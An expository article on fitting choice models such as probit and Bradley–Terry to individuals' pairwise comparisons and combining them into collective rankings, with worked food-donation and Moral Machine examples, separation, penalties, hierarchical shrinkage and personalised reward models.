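# Learning individual preferences from pairwise comparisons and combining them into one collective model

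## How single choices become a collective model

Learning preferences from pairwise comparisons means showing a person two options at a time, recording which one she prefers, and fitting a statistical model that predicts her choices between options she has never seen. Psychologists and statisticians developed the basic models in the twentieth century, at first to measure things that have no natural unit, such as the quality of handwriting. Computer scientists have since fitted the same models to many people's answers and combined the results into one collective model that ranks options for the whole group.

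The Pittsburgh nonprofit 412 Food Rescue takes calls from shops with surplus food, picks an organisation such as a food pantry to receive it, and posts the trip on an app for volunteer drivers. *WeBuildAI*, a 2019 study by Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, describes how staff made these matches by hand, with each dispatcher handling over 100 donations on a busy day. Staff often chose recipients for convenience, and 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations. Sending food to the nearest pantry spares volunteers a long drive, but donors are often in wealthier areas, so the nearest pantry may not be the neediest. Calculation alone can't settle how much farther volunteers should drive to reach a poorer neighbourhood, so Lee and colleagues asked donors, recipient organisations, volunteers and staff.

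Each pantry that could take a given donation is an alternative. Its feature vector, x, contains numbers for its distance from the donor, the local poverty rate, its clients' income, their access to food, the size of the organisation, and the time since its last donation. In a pairwise comparison, a person sees the feature vectors of two pantries and chooses which one should get the food. Her weight vector, θ, contains a number for how much she values each feature. Multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results gives the alternative's score, θ·x. Anyone who knows θ can therefore score a pantry that has never come up before. This matters because nobody could rank every possible alternative in advance, since distance alone can take any value.

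In this invented example, four pantries could take tonight's delivery, and only two features matter, distance in miles and poverty rate in per cent. A volunteer and a donor both have weights θ = (−1, 0.1), so a poverty rate ten percentage points higher makes up for one extra mile. A pantry director has θ = (−1, 0.4), so 2.5 points are enough.

| Pantry | Distance | Poverty rate | Score, volunteer and donor | Score, director |
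|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 30 | −1 | 8 |
| C | 7 | 35 | −3.5 | 7 |
| D | 10 | 40 | −6 | 6 |

The volunteer and the donor rank the pantries A, B, C, D. The director ranks them B, C, D, A.

### Noise and the two choice formulas

The volunteer may switch from A to B when asked about the same pair a week later. A random utility model accounts for this by adding a random amount to each score on each occasion and assuming that the person picks the alternative with the higher total. This noise almost never changes the answer when the two scores are far apart, but the answer is close to a coin toss when they are nearly equal.

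The exact formula depends on the shape of the noise. Normally distributed noise gives the Thurstone–Mosteller model, or probit, in which the chance of choosing x over z is

$$P(x \succ z) = \Phi\big(\theta \cdot (x - z)\big),$$

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies to the left of t. (Each alternative's noise has variance ½ here, so that the difference between two of them has variance 1.) Noise from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that statisticians use for extremes such as the year's highest flood, gives the Bradley–Terry model, or logit:

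$$P(x \succ z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta \cdot (x - z)}}.$$

For the volunteer, A leads B by one point. The probit formula turns that lead into an 84% chance of choosing A, and the logit formula turns it into 73%. Most of this gap comes from a difference in scale. The logit noise is more spread out, so when a statistician fits both models to the same answers, the logit weights come out larger to compensate. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) note in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* that the fitted models are usually very similar.

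Both formulas use only the difference between two scores. Doubling all the volunteer's weights doubles that difference, which raises her chance of choosing A over B under the logit formula from 73% to 88% but leaves her ranking of the pantries unchanged. The direction of θ therefore reflects her trade-offs, and its length her consistency. Two people who rank every set of pantries identically can still have different weight vectors, because one may choose more consistently than the other.

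### Where the formulas come from

The probit model goes back to *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) by Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago who wanted a scale for things like handwriting specimens and children's drawings. He started from the fact that a single observer, shown the same pair repeatedly, gives different answers. He supposed that each specimen produces a fluctuating impression, normally distributed around its most common value, and that the observer prefers whichever specimen makes the better impression at that moment. How often the observer prefers A to B then indicates how far apart they are on the scale. In Case V, the simplest of his five versions, the impressions of all specimens fluctuate equally, and the distance is √2 times the point on the standard normal curve below which that proportion lies. If the observer prefers A 84% of the time, A is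 about 1.41 units above B. Thurstone thought Case V suitable for "rather coarse scaling" and expected a less simplified version to prove more useful, but later work on collective models adapted Case V.

Thurstone's theory concerned one person judging many times, but he also wanted to apply it to a group in which each member judges each pair only once. Differences between people then stand in for fluctuations within one person. He was more cautious about this use, and considered the substitution safe unless the judges are "split in some curious way", with some biased towards or against certain features of what they are judging. The three people deciding about the food are split in this way over poverty. A collective model fitted to everyone's answers at once relies on the same substitution, even though the people whose answers one would want to combine are those who disagree about values.

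Hamilton and colleagues trace the logit model to Ernst Zermelo, who wrote about chess in 1928, and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who rediscovered it independently in 1952 and after whom it is named. In its original form, each item i has a positive strength π<sub>i</sub>, and the chance that i beats j is π<sub>i</sub> / (π<sub>i</sub> + π<sub>j</sub>). In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley names food technology, marketing research and sport as the most notable fields of application.

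R. Duncan Luce reached the same formula in 1959 without mentioning noise. His Choice Axiom requires, in effect, that the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on offer. If someone picks pantry A twice as often as pantry B when four are open, she must also pick A twice as often as B when only those two are open. Choice probabilities satisfy the axiom if and only if every option has a fixed strength and is chosen with probability proportional to that strength. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. In 1967, W. A. Thompson and J. Singh connected this result to Thurstone's model by showing that his fluctuating impressions yield the logit model if they follow an extreme-value distribution, such as the Gumbel, instead of a bell curve.

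A model that estimates a separate strength for every item can't predict choices involving an item that nobody has compared. A. Springall's version solves this by calculating strength from an item's features. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Bradley Terry model*, the logarithm of an item's strength is a weighted sum of its features, log π = θ·x. Substituting this into the strength formula gives the logit formula above.

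If two items have strengths of 9 and 1, people choose the first 90% of the time, but it is not necessarily nine times as good. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) make this objection to a kidney exchange scheme in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. They point out that if people favour a young patient over an old one with probability 0.9, it does not follow that society gains nine times as much from treating the young one.

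### Three voters, two winners

So far each person has her own model. Combining these models usually starts with the preference profile, which is the share of voters who hold each possible ranking. For the four pantries, two thirds of the voters hold the ranking A, B, C, D and one third hold B, C, D, A. No voter holds any of the other 22 possible rankings.

Majority voting compares the pantries two at a time. A beats each of B, C and D by two votes to one, so A wins. The Borda count gives a pantry one point for every pantry that a voter ranks below it. A gets 3 + 3 + 0 = 6 points, B gets 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, C gets 4 and D gets 1, so B wins. The rules pick different winners because the majority vote between A and B counts only which of the two each voter prefers, while the Borda count also reflects that the director ranks A last and that nobody ranks B lower than second.

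That can be seen as a point in Borda's favour, but the extra information depends on which other pantries are open. If C and D close for the evening, A beats B by two Borda points to one, although nobody has changed her mind about A or B. Noothigattu and colleagues say that a method lacks stability when removing losing alternatives can change the winner, and they construct a five-alternative case in which the Borda count fails in this way. This matters little in a single election, but a system that applies the same preferences to a different small set of alternatives every day will eventually run into it, and its decisions may then look inconsistent.

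### Collect, learn, summarise, aggregate

Noothigattu and colleagues proposed a general scheme for building such systems and tested it on autonomous vehicle dilemmas, using answers from 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine website. First, each voter compares pairs of alternatives, ideally a few dozen. Second, the system learns a model of each voter's preferences from her answers. Third, it combines the individual models into one summary model that approximates the preferences of all voters over all possible alternatives. Fourth, when a decision comes up, it uses the summary model to work out a preference profile for the alternatives at hand and applies a voting rule to that profile.

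A single random utility model can produce a whole profile of voters' rankings because its noise gives every ranking of the alternatives some probability. Noothigattu and colleagues interpret those probabilities as shares of the electorate, so a ranking with probability 0.3 counts as the ranking of 30% of the voters.

In their implementation, the summary model is a probit model whose θ is the plain average of the individual weight vectors. For the food donation, the average is (−1, 0.2), which gives the four pantries scores of 1, 2, 0 and −2, so B comes first. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that with a summary model of this kind, the alternative with the highest score always wins or ties for first under any voting rule that treats voters alike, treats alternatives alike and never harms an alternative for moving up in someone's ranking. Nearly all familiar rules meet these conditions, so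 the choice among them doesn't matter, and the machine can pick the highest-scoring alternative without holding an election. With such a model, the Borda count and some other rules are also stable.

The result is elegant but easy to read too much into. Majority voting and the Borda count disagreed about the three actual people. They agree about the summary model because its profile doesn't preserve the original split. In that profile a clear majority prefers B to A, although two of the three people prefer A. The summarising step determined the outcome before any voting rule was applied.

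### Four routes to a collective decision

Noothigattu and colleagues summarise the individual models because a car whose brakes have failed cannot run millions of them in a split second. Matching a food donation is less urgent, and Lee and colleagues skipped this step. For every donation, each stakeholder's model ranks all the possible recipients, and the Borda count combines the rankings. Other systems never fit individual models. The four approaches in use differ in what they retain about individuals.

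- Fit a model to each person and average the parameters. This draws on everyone's trade-offs in full, but retains only their centre.
- Fit a model to each person and let the models vote, an arrangement known as virtual democracy. Every individual model stays in service, and each decision uses only the order in which it places the alternatives at hand.
- Pool the answers and fit once. What remains is how often people chose one kind of alternative over another, with no record of who did the choosing.
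- Keep several models, say one for the volunteer and the donor together and one for the director, along with the size of each group. The main lines of disagreement survive and the differences within each group disappear.

Reward models that steer the training of language models are usually fitted to pooled answers. Pooling loses information, as the pantry example shows. In the pooled answers, A beats B two times out of three. Three people who each leaned only slightly towards A would produce the same figure, and sending the food to B would hardly bother any of them. With the actual three people, either choice overrules someone who has a firm view. The pooled record does not distinguish the two situations, so Thurstone's caveat has practical consequences here.

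In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) rank three of these routes by how much information about individuals' beliefs each one uses: pooling uses the least, voting uses more, and merging the individual models uses the most. They treat merging as a best case, arguing that if nobody can combine preferences well even with every θ known exactly, methods that start from less information cannot be expected to do so.

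The argument is reasonable about information, but the routes also differ in the outputs they can produce. A merged model must apply the same weights to every decision, which a vote does not have to do. In Baharav and colleagues' own experiments with voters selected for strong disagreement, a voting rule that adjusts its rankings from one batch of decisions to the next brought each group closer to its proportional share of agreement than any single weight vector they tried.

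## Fitting a model to one person's choices

The pantry example started from known weight vectors. In practice, a statistician has only a list of answers and must estimate θ from them. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the θ that makes the person's answers most probable.

### From answers to a formula

Suppose someone answers n comparisons. In comparison j she chooses x<sub>j</sub> and rejects z<sub>j</sub>, and d<sub>j</sub> = x<sub>j</sub> − z<sub>j</sub> is the difference between their feature vectors. If the volunteer sends the food to pantry A (1 mile away, poverty rate 10%) rather than pantry B (4 miles, 30%), her answer contributes d = (−3, −20). The fit needs nothing else from the comparison, since the difference in score is θ·d. If her answers are independent of one another once θ is fixed, the chance of the whole list is the product of the separate chances.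 Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, the log-likelihood:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \log F(\theta \cdot d_j),$$

where F is Φ for the probit and the logistic function 1/(1 + e<sup>−t</sup>) for the logit. Noothigattu and colleagues maximise the probit version separately for each voter. The logit version is ordinary logistic regression on the differences, so any statistics package can fit it.

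The maximum is easy to find because this function is concave. Its graph never curves upwards, so there are no lower peaks where a search could get stuck. For the logit, the second derivative of log F(t) is −p(1 − p), where p = F(t), which is never positive. For the probit it is −r(r + t), where r is the height of the bell curve at t divided by Φ(t). This is negative because r and r + t are both always positive. Each term of the sum is therefore a concave function of θ·d<sub>j</sub>, which is linear in θ. Linear substitution and addition both preserve concavity, so the whole sum is concave in θ. A program can start at any θ and keep moving uphill, which made it practical for Noothigattu and colleagues to fit 1.3 million separate models.

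In the logit case, the slope is the sum of (1 − p<sub>j</sub>)d<sub>j</sub>, where p<sub>j</sub> is the probability of her jth answer under the current θ. Each answer pulls θ in the direction of its difference vector d<sub>j</sub>, weakly if the current weights already make that answer nearly certain and at close to full strength if they make it improbable. The pulls cancel at the maximum.

### Twenty answers from a dispatcher

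A dispatcher at the food charity answers twenty invented questions. In ten, the two pantries differ only in distance, by one mile, and she picks the nearer one eight times. In the other ten, they differ only in poverty rate, by ten percentage points, and she picks the poorer one six times. Feature 1 is the miles of driving saved and feature 2 is the poverty rate in units of ten percentage points, so that both weights are positive.

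No question varies both features, so each weight can be fitted separately. For distance, let p be the modelled chance of choosing the nearer pantry. Each of the eight answers favoring the nearer pantry adds 1 − p to the slope of the log-likelihood in θ<sub>1</sub>, and each of the two others subtracts p. The slope is zero at p = 0.8, the proportion of times she chose the nearer pantry. The logit weight is the logarithm of the odds, so θ<sub>1</sub> = ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 = 1.39. Likewise, θ<sub>2</sub> = ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 = 0.41.

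The model can now predict a choice she has never faced, between two pantries where one is a mile nearer but has a poverty rate 20 points lower. The nearer pantry's score is higher by ln 4 − 2 ln 1.5 = 0.58, which gives a 64% chance that she chooses it. A probit fitted to the same answers has smaller weights, 0.84 and 0.25, but predicts nearly the same chance, 63%.

Neither figure is very reliable. The usual large-sample formula, itself crude with so few answers, gives the logit prediction a 95% interval of 8% to 97%. The prediction also assumes that a gap of 20 points counts exactly twice as much as a gap of 10, which she was never asked about.

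### When the estimate runs to infinity

Now suppose the dispatcher picks the nearer pantry all ten times. Every answer favours a higher θ<sub>1</sub>. The probability of her ten answers is 4% at θ<sub>1</sub> = 1, 62% at θ<sub>1</sub> = 3 and 94% at θ<sub>1</sub> = 5. It keeps rising towards 100% as θ<sub>1</sub> increases, so the maximum likelihood estimate is infinite.

Statisticians call this separation. A person's answers are completely separated if some weight vector gives the chosen alternative the higher score in every comparison. They are quasi-completely separated if some weight vector never gives the chosen alternative the lower score but leaves ties. The dispatcher's answers are quasi-completely separated, because a weight on distance alone gets all ten distance questions right and leaves the poverty questions tied. If neither kind of weight vector exists, the answers overlap.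 A. Albert and J. A. Anderson proved in 1984 that the logistic regression estimate has an infinite component exactly when the data are separated in either way. Candès and Sur (2018) note in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* that the same condition applies to the probit model.

Maximum likelihood cannot estimate the weights of someone whose answers all fit a single set of trade-offs, even though she might seem to be the ideal respondent. Complete separation also does not determine the direction of θ. Usually many directions predict every answer correctly, and scaling up θ in any of them brings the probability of the answers arbitrarily close to 100%.

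Software can return a finite estimate without warning when the true estimate is infinite. Kosmidis and Firth (2018), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, fitted a Bradley–Terry model to 262 basketball games from part of a season, in which the Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of theirs. The software estimated the team's strength relative to the San Antonio Spurs as −19.24, with a standard error of 844.97 and no warning. The true estimate was minus infinity. A routine significance test found no evidence that the two teams differed, although the Spurs had won 13 of their 17 games. *Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall* (2026) reports a similar case in another kind of data, with a coefficient of 15.98 and a standard error of 602.91. The usual symptom of separation is a large weight with an enormous standard error, and a linear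 program can check for separation before the model is fitted.

More data makes finite estimates more likely but doesn't guarantee them. *Bounded-memory adjusted scores estimation in generalized linear models with large data sets* (2023) reports infinite estimates in a probit regression with about 5.5 million observations and 37 features. For normally distributed features, the number of answers needed per feature has a sharp threshold. Thomas Cover showed that if a person answers by tossing a coin, and the numbers of answers and features are both large, her answers almost certainly overlap when there are more than two per feature and are almost certainly separated when there are fewer. Candès and Sur proved that the threshold is higher when answers depend more strongly on the features, and that it grows without limit as choices become more predictable. *The existence of maximum likelihood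 estimate* (2019) extends the threshold from the logit to a wide range of models with two possible outcomes.

### Penalties and priors

The cure is to make large weights costly. The simplest version subtracts a multiple of the squared length of θ from the log-likelihood:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The log-likelihood cannot exceed zero, while the penalty grows without bound, so for any positive λ the penalized log-likelihood has exactly one peak, at a finite θ. In Bayesian terms, this peak is the most probable θ if each weight has a normal prior with mean zero and variance 1/λ. The penalty treats all weights alike, so features need to be put on a common scale before fitting. Otherwise, switching a feature from miles to kilometres would change the predictions.

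Kosmidis and Firth study a different penalty, based on the Jeffreys prior. It adds half the logarithm of a determinant that measures how much information the answers give about θ. As the weights grow, every answer becomes nearly certain and gives almost no information, so the logarithm falls towards minus infinity, which keeps the estimate finite. For the dispatcher's questions, the penalty has the same effect as adding half an answer to each side, so ten out of ten becomes 10.5 out of 11.

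| Method | Weight and predicted chance, 8 of 10 | Weight and predicted chance, 10 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 1.39, 80% | infinite, 100% |
| Jeffreys penalty | 1.22, 77% | 3.04, 95% |
| Normal prior with variance 1 | 0.90, 71% | 1.63, 84% |

Both penalties pull the prediction towards 50%, but with ten answers the choice between them makes a large difference. If someone never chose the farther pantry, the predicted chance that she will choose it next time is 5% under one penalty and 16% under the other, and it's impossible to tell from her answers which is right.

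Kosmidis and Firth prove that the Jeffreys penalty gives finite estimates for the logit, the probit and several other models, but only if the difference vectors have full rank, meaning that the questions vary the features in at least as many independent ways as there are weights. If there are fewer questions than weights, the determinant is zero for every θ. They also point out that any fixed set of questions allows only finitely many answer sheets, and therefore only finitely many estimates, all of them finite. The usual confidence intervals must then miss a person's true weights if those weights are large enough. A normal prior works with any number of questions, but it requires choosing λ, for example by learning the prior from other people's answers.

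### What the answers leave open

Some quantities can't be learned from comparisons, no matter how many the person answers. One is the intercept, a constant added to every score, which cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. A feature's contribution to the score also cancels if the two alternatives never differ on that feature. If the charity only showed the dispatcher pairs of equally large pantries, her answers would not reveal the weight she puts on size.

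Redundant features are also a problem, because different weights can then fit the same choices equally well. Noothigattu and colleagues describe each outcome of a Moral Machine dilemma by 23 features. One records whether the people at risk are passengers or pedestrians, one records whether they are crossing legally, and 20 count characters of different types, such as pregnant women, male athletes and dogs. The last is the total number of characters, which is the sum of those 20 counts. Adding 1 to the weight on the total and subtracting 1 from each of the 20 character weights leaves every score unchanged, so infinitely many weight vectors make identical predictions. A large weight on the total can't be interpreted by itself, because only its sum with a character's own weight affects any choice.

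With a normal prior, however, the extra feature changes the predictions. The weight on the total can capture the value the characters share, so the penalty pulls the 20 types towards that value rather than towards zero. If a visitor never saw a dilemma with a female doctor, the fitted model values her like an average character. Without the total, her value would be zero. Treating an unseen character as average is a sensible assumption about lives, but it comes from the choice of features, not from the visitor's answers.

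The most consequential ambiguity concerns the length of θ. *DT-PBO* (2025) writes the probit probability with the noise left visible, as

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{f(x) - f(z)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

where f is the person's score and σ the standard deviation of the noise on each alternative. Doubling all scores and doubling the noise changes nothing. To get a single answer, the modeller has to fix one of them, and Noothigattu and colleagues fix the noise variance at ½. The fitted θ is then the strength of the person's preferences divided by the noisiness of her answers. Someone who cares intensely about poverty but answers on a crowded bus can end up with the same θ as someone who cares mildly and answers with great care. A poor choice of features also shortens θ, because choices that follow a rule the model can't express look like noise.

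A vector's length has no effect on one person's ranking, so *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) scales every vector to length one. Without this scaling, longer vectors would count for more in an average of different people's vectors.

### Fourteen answers and 23 weights

A Moral Machine session consists of 13 dilemmas, and the average visitor answered about 14. Even without the redundant total, there are 22 weights to estimate. With fewer answers than weights, one can normally solve the equations θ·d<sub>j</sub> = 1 for all the answers at once. Some weight vector then fits every answer, and even a visitor who clicked at random looks perfectly consistent. This can fail when some of the difference vectors are combinations of others, for instance because a visitor saw nearly the same dilemma twice and answered it differently.

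For a typical visitor, then, the maximum likelihood estimate does not exist. Noothigattu and colleagues nevertheless describe plain maximum likelihood, with no mention of a penalty or prior, and average the fitted vectors. Those vectors were probably finite because the optimisation program stopped once further steps brought almost no improvement, as happened with the 76ers. If so, the stopping rule largely determined the lengths of the vectors, and the starting point and search method influenced their directions. An individual visitor's θ is therefore weak evidence of what that visitor values, and Noothigattu and colleagues concede that 14 comparisons may be too few for truly accurate models of individual voters. The final average could still be accurate, since errors of this sort may partly cancel over a million people.

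### How many answers are enough

Noothigattu and colleagues simulated voters with known weights to see how accuracy grows with the number of answers. They gave 20 voters weights on ten features, drawn from normal distributions with a shared mean, and generated each voter's answers from the probit model. After fitting θ to the answers, they took sets of five alternatives, computed each set's Borda winner from the true weights and from the fitted ones, and recorded how often the two winners matched. They then varied one part of the set-up at a time.

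| Set-up | 30 comparisons per voter | 100 comparisons per voter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 features, 20 voters, 5 alternatives | 84.3% | 92.4% |
| 40 voters instead of 20 | 89.3% | 94.9% |
| 3 alternatives instead of 5 | 88.8% | 93.5% |
| 20 features instead of 10 | 74.6% | 88.2% |

These percentages measure agreement on the collective winner, not success in predicting any one voter's answers. In the row with 40 voters, each voter still answers 30 questions, so the individual models are no better, but the score rises by five points because independent errors cancel out in a larger group. At 30 comparisons per voter, doubling the number of features lowers the score by almost ten points. The Moral Machine has more features than any row of the table and fewer than half as many answers per voter as the first column.

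The simulated voters were also unusually easy to learn. They follow the fitted model exactly, and their weights are so large relative to the noise that only about 6% of their answers go against their own scores. This consistency makes separation especially likely. Such voters need to give roughly ten answers per feature for finite estimates, according to the probit version of Candès and Sur's threshold. With ten features and 30 answers, most of the simulated estimates should have been infinite as well. The good scores suggest that a stopped search can still find a usable direction for the weights, which is most of what is needed to pick a winner, but they are little evidence that the lengths are right.

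Many of the stakeholders in Lee and colleagues' food donation project answered up to 100 comparisons, and Noothigattu and colleagues report that the resulting models predicted individual answers with roughly 90% accuracy. Those stakeholders knew the subject well and answered carefully, so the result shows what is possible with motivated participants rather than what to expect from visitors to a website.

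### Scores that are not weighted sums

A weighted sum can't express every reasonable preference. A volunteer may hardly notice the difference between one mile and two but refuse to drive more than ten, or she may care about poverty only among nearby pantries. The simplest remedy is to add features, such as the square of the distance or the product of distance and poverty. The score remains linear in θ and the log-likelihood remains concave, but the number of weights grows quickly. The six features in the food donation project become 27 with all squares and pairwise products, and estimating the extra weights requires more answers.

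A Gaussian process replaces the fixed list of weights with a probability distribution over whole score functions, under which the scores of any set of alternatives follow a joint normal distribution. A formula called a kernel sets the correlation between the scores of two alternatives, which is usually higher when their features are more alike. Fitting the model multiplies this prior by the probit probability of each answer. The result has no exact formula, but a normal distribution centred on its peak can approximate it, as *DT-PBO* describes. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) gives the example of a fictional Alice, whose tastes in brownies, fruitcake and ice cream vary with the day. The fitted model estimates a utility curve for each dessert, with a 95% band around it.

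*Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2018) recommends Gaussian processes, a flexible type of model, when data are scarce. Their advantage is that they estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. A system can use these estimates to choose the next question where the model is least certain about the person's preferences, then refit the model after each answer. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) makes this practical by showing that learning preferences with a Gaussian process is the same problem as sorting pairs into two classes with a special kernel, so methods for choosing informative questions in classification also work for preferences.

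Flexible models still need more data. With a kernel based on similarity, an answer is informative only about alternatives that resemble those in the question. For a pantry unlike any that the volunteer has judged, the prediction moves back towards the prior, which gives even odds if it treats all alternatives alike. A linear model would extrapolate, rightly or wrongly. A few dozen questions can cover two features reasonably well, but with 23 features almost every new alternative is far from the old ones. Models without a common list of weights also can't be merged by averaging θ. Noothigattu and colleagues accept that richer scores would need new methods for both learning and summarising.

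Neural networks need far more data still. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019) predicts Moral Machine decisions with a network that has three hidden layers of 32 units each. The connections between those layers alone have 2,048 weights, too many to determine from one visitor's 14 answers. Like a simple choice model, the network's final layer values each side by weighting features, but the earlier layers construct those features from the data. The network could also value a girl on the left differently from a girl on the right, which the choice models in the same comparison could not do.

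*Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) found that, with a large enough dataset, a neural network predicts Moral Machine decisions better than simple choice models do. Wherever a rational choice model's predictions differed from the network's, the researchers looked for a missing principle and added it, until the interpretable model predicted about as well as the network. Three of the subtler moral patterns they found this way held up in new, preregistered experiments. Much of the network's advantage therefore came from features that the simple models lacked. Once researchers have found such features in many people's answers, they can add them to a linear model of one person's choices.

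## Borrowing information from other people when each answers few questions

Fourteen answers cannot determine a Moral Machine visitor's 22 weights, but more than a million other people have answered the same kinds of dilemma. If nearly all of them would save a child before a dog, this visitor probably would too, even if she never faced that choice. A hierarchical model makes such predictions systematically by estimating everyone's weights together and using what people have in common to fill the gaps in each person's answers.

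### Individuals drawn from a population

The model has two levels. Each person i has a weight vector θ<sub>i</sub>, which produces her answers through the logit or probit formula. The weight vectors themselves come from a population distribution, usually a normal one:

$$\theta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \Sigma).$$

The vector μ contains the population's average weights. The covariance matrix Σ describes how much people vary on each weight and which weights tend to rise and fall together. Both are unknown, so a Bayesian fit estimates them along with the individual weights. It multiplies the probability of everyone's answers given their weights, the density of those weights given μ and Σ, and a prior for μ and Σ. The population distribution then acts like the normal prior of the previous section for each individual, except that other people's answers set its centre and width.

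We can estimate how much people vary even when every individual estimate is poor. Fitted weights differ from person to person because people have different values and because a handful of answers leaves a large error in each estimate. The variances from these two sources add up, so if the estimates of one weight have a variance of 0.875 across many people, and the error in each has a variance of 0.625, then people's true weights have a variance of 0.25. The full model extends this calculation to many weights and unequal errors. It also works for people whose answers are separated and who have no finite estimate of their own.

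### A shrinkage calculation

The dispatcher in the previous section picked the nearer pantry eight times out of ten, which gave her a logit weight of 1.39 on distance. The large-sample variance of that estimate is 1/(10 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.625. Suppose that dispatchers in general have a mean weight of 0.5 with a variance of 0.25. If the error in her estimate is roughly normal, the best guess is an average of the two figures, each weighted by the inverse of its variance:

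$$\frac{1.39/0.625 + 0.5/0.25}{1/0.625 + 1/0.25} = \frac{2.22 + 2}{1.6 + 4} \approx 0.75.$$

Her own answers get 1.6/5.6, or 29%, of the weight, and the population mean gets the rest. Statisticians use the term shrinkage for this pull towards the population mean, which lowers the predicted chance that she picks the nearer pantry from 80% to 68%. (The normal approximation is slightly off here. The exact peak is at 0.78.) The population mean gets less weight as she answers more questions. If she had picked the nearer pantry 80 times out of 100, her own answers would get 80% of the weight and the estimate would be 1.21.

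The population also helps with the dispatcher who picked the nearer pantry all ten times. The two penalties in the previous section gave a 95% and an 84% chance that she would do so again, and her answers gave no basis for choosing between them. With this population, her most probable weight is 1.12, which gives a 75% chance. This is well below her perfect record because dispatchers who nearly always choose the nearer pantry are rare in this population, and ten answers are weak evidence that she is one of them.

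### Eight answers from each visitor

In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) applied a hierarchical logit model to the Moral Machine. They first reduced the 24 numbers describing an outcome to 18 more abstract features, such as young, old, female and doctor. A female doctor counts as both female and a doctor, so an answer about her also gives information about how the respondent values other women and other doctors.

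The covariance matrix also lets a person's answers about one feature change her estimated weight on another. In Kim and colleagues' example, a culture that values infants highly probably values pregnancy highly too. Suppose that these two weights have equal variance in the population and a correlation of 0.8. If a visitor's answers about infants raise her estimated weight on infants by 0.5, her estimated weight on pregnancy rises by 0.4, even if she has never seen a pregnant woman in a dilemma.

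To test the model, Kim and colleagues used the first 13 answers from each of 10,000 visitors. They sampled groups of 4 to 128 people, fitted the model to each person's first eight answers and predicted the remaining five. They compared it with three simpler models. Two gave everybody the same weights, one on the original characters and the other on the abstract features. The third was fitted to each person separately under a fixed prior.

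The hierarchical model became more accurate as the group grew, even though each person still gave only eight answers. The separate fits did not improve, because they don't use other people's answers. Kim and colleagues attribute the hierarchical model's advantage over the separate fits to its group level, and its advantage over the shared weights to its allowance for individual differences. They plot the accuracies but don't give the numbers in the text, so the experiment is better evidence that borrowing helps than of how much it helps.

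A second check used response times, which the model had not been fitted to. Among 1,727 American visitors, responses took longer on dilemmas where the model gave each option a probability close to 50%, as one would expect if the fitted scores reflect how hard people find a decision.

### Learning the features too

The Moral Machine generates its dilemmas from a list of characters, which supplies the features. A reward model scores a language model's responses so that training can favour the high-scoring ones. Text comes with no list of features, and it is not obvious in advance which properties of a response people care about. Shared-basis models learn the features from the comparisons. A single neural network, shared by everyone, turns a response x into a short list of numbers φ(x), and person i's score for x is θ<sub>i</sub>·φ(x). Each component of φ is itself a reward function, and θ<sub>i</sub>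 contains the person's coefficients on these functions.

In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) derive this design from recommender systems. A table of scores with a row for each of 1,000 people and a column for each of 10,000 responses has ten million cells, and filling it in directly means estimating every one. If every row is a combination of the same five basic rows, 5,000 coefficients and 50,000 basic scores are enough. Such a table has low rank, which gives the method its name. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) independently arrived at the same architecture in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*. *PAL* (2024) uses a variant in which each person has an ideal point, a weighted mix of shared prototypes, and prefers whichever response is closer to it.

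Training requires a record of who gave each answer. It adjusts the network and each person's coefficients together to make the recorded answers as probable as possible. For a new person, the network stays fixed and only her few coefficients are estimated, using the ordinary logistic regression of the previous section.

The first stage is harder to optimise because the coefficients multiply features that are themselves unknown. The log-likelihood is therefore no longer concave, and a search can get stuck on a lower peak. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, found that results varied widely between runs until they started from a matrix factorisation of the raw answers and penalised large coefficients. They also note that the solution is never unique, because any invertible mixing of the features can be undone by the inverse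 mixing of the coefficients. A large coefficient on the third feature therefore has no meaning outside the model that produced it, although people fitted on the same learned features can still be compared with one another.

Reusing features from a pooled reward model does not work nearly as well. Barreto and colleagues took a model trained without distinguishing between people and refitted only its last layer to each newcomer's ten answers. The refitted model did no better than the original. A likely reason is that a property which half the people like and half dislike cancels out in the pooled answers, so training does little to make the network represent it, even though a personal model needs it.

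### How many answers a new person needs

Bose and colleagues tested their method on people whose answers had not been used to learn the basis. They fitted each new person's coefficients to a few of her answers and counted how often the model picked the response she preferred in other comparisons.

| Data | Answers per new person | Pooled model | Shared basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, 643 new people | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |
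| Reddit summaries, 20 new workers | 50 | 60.0–64.3% | 66.2–66.7% |
| PersonalLLM, 1,000 new simulated users | 9 | 86.4–93.1% | 93.3–96.1% |

PRISM contains conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries held with language models. In the Reddit data, workers chose between two summaries of a post. The ranges for that data cover two cases, in which the 20 workers who supplied the basis gave either 100 or 150 answers each. The last row covers three levels of disagreement among simulated users.

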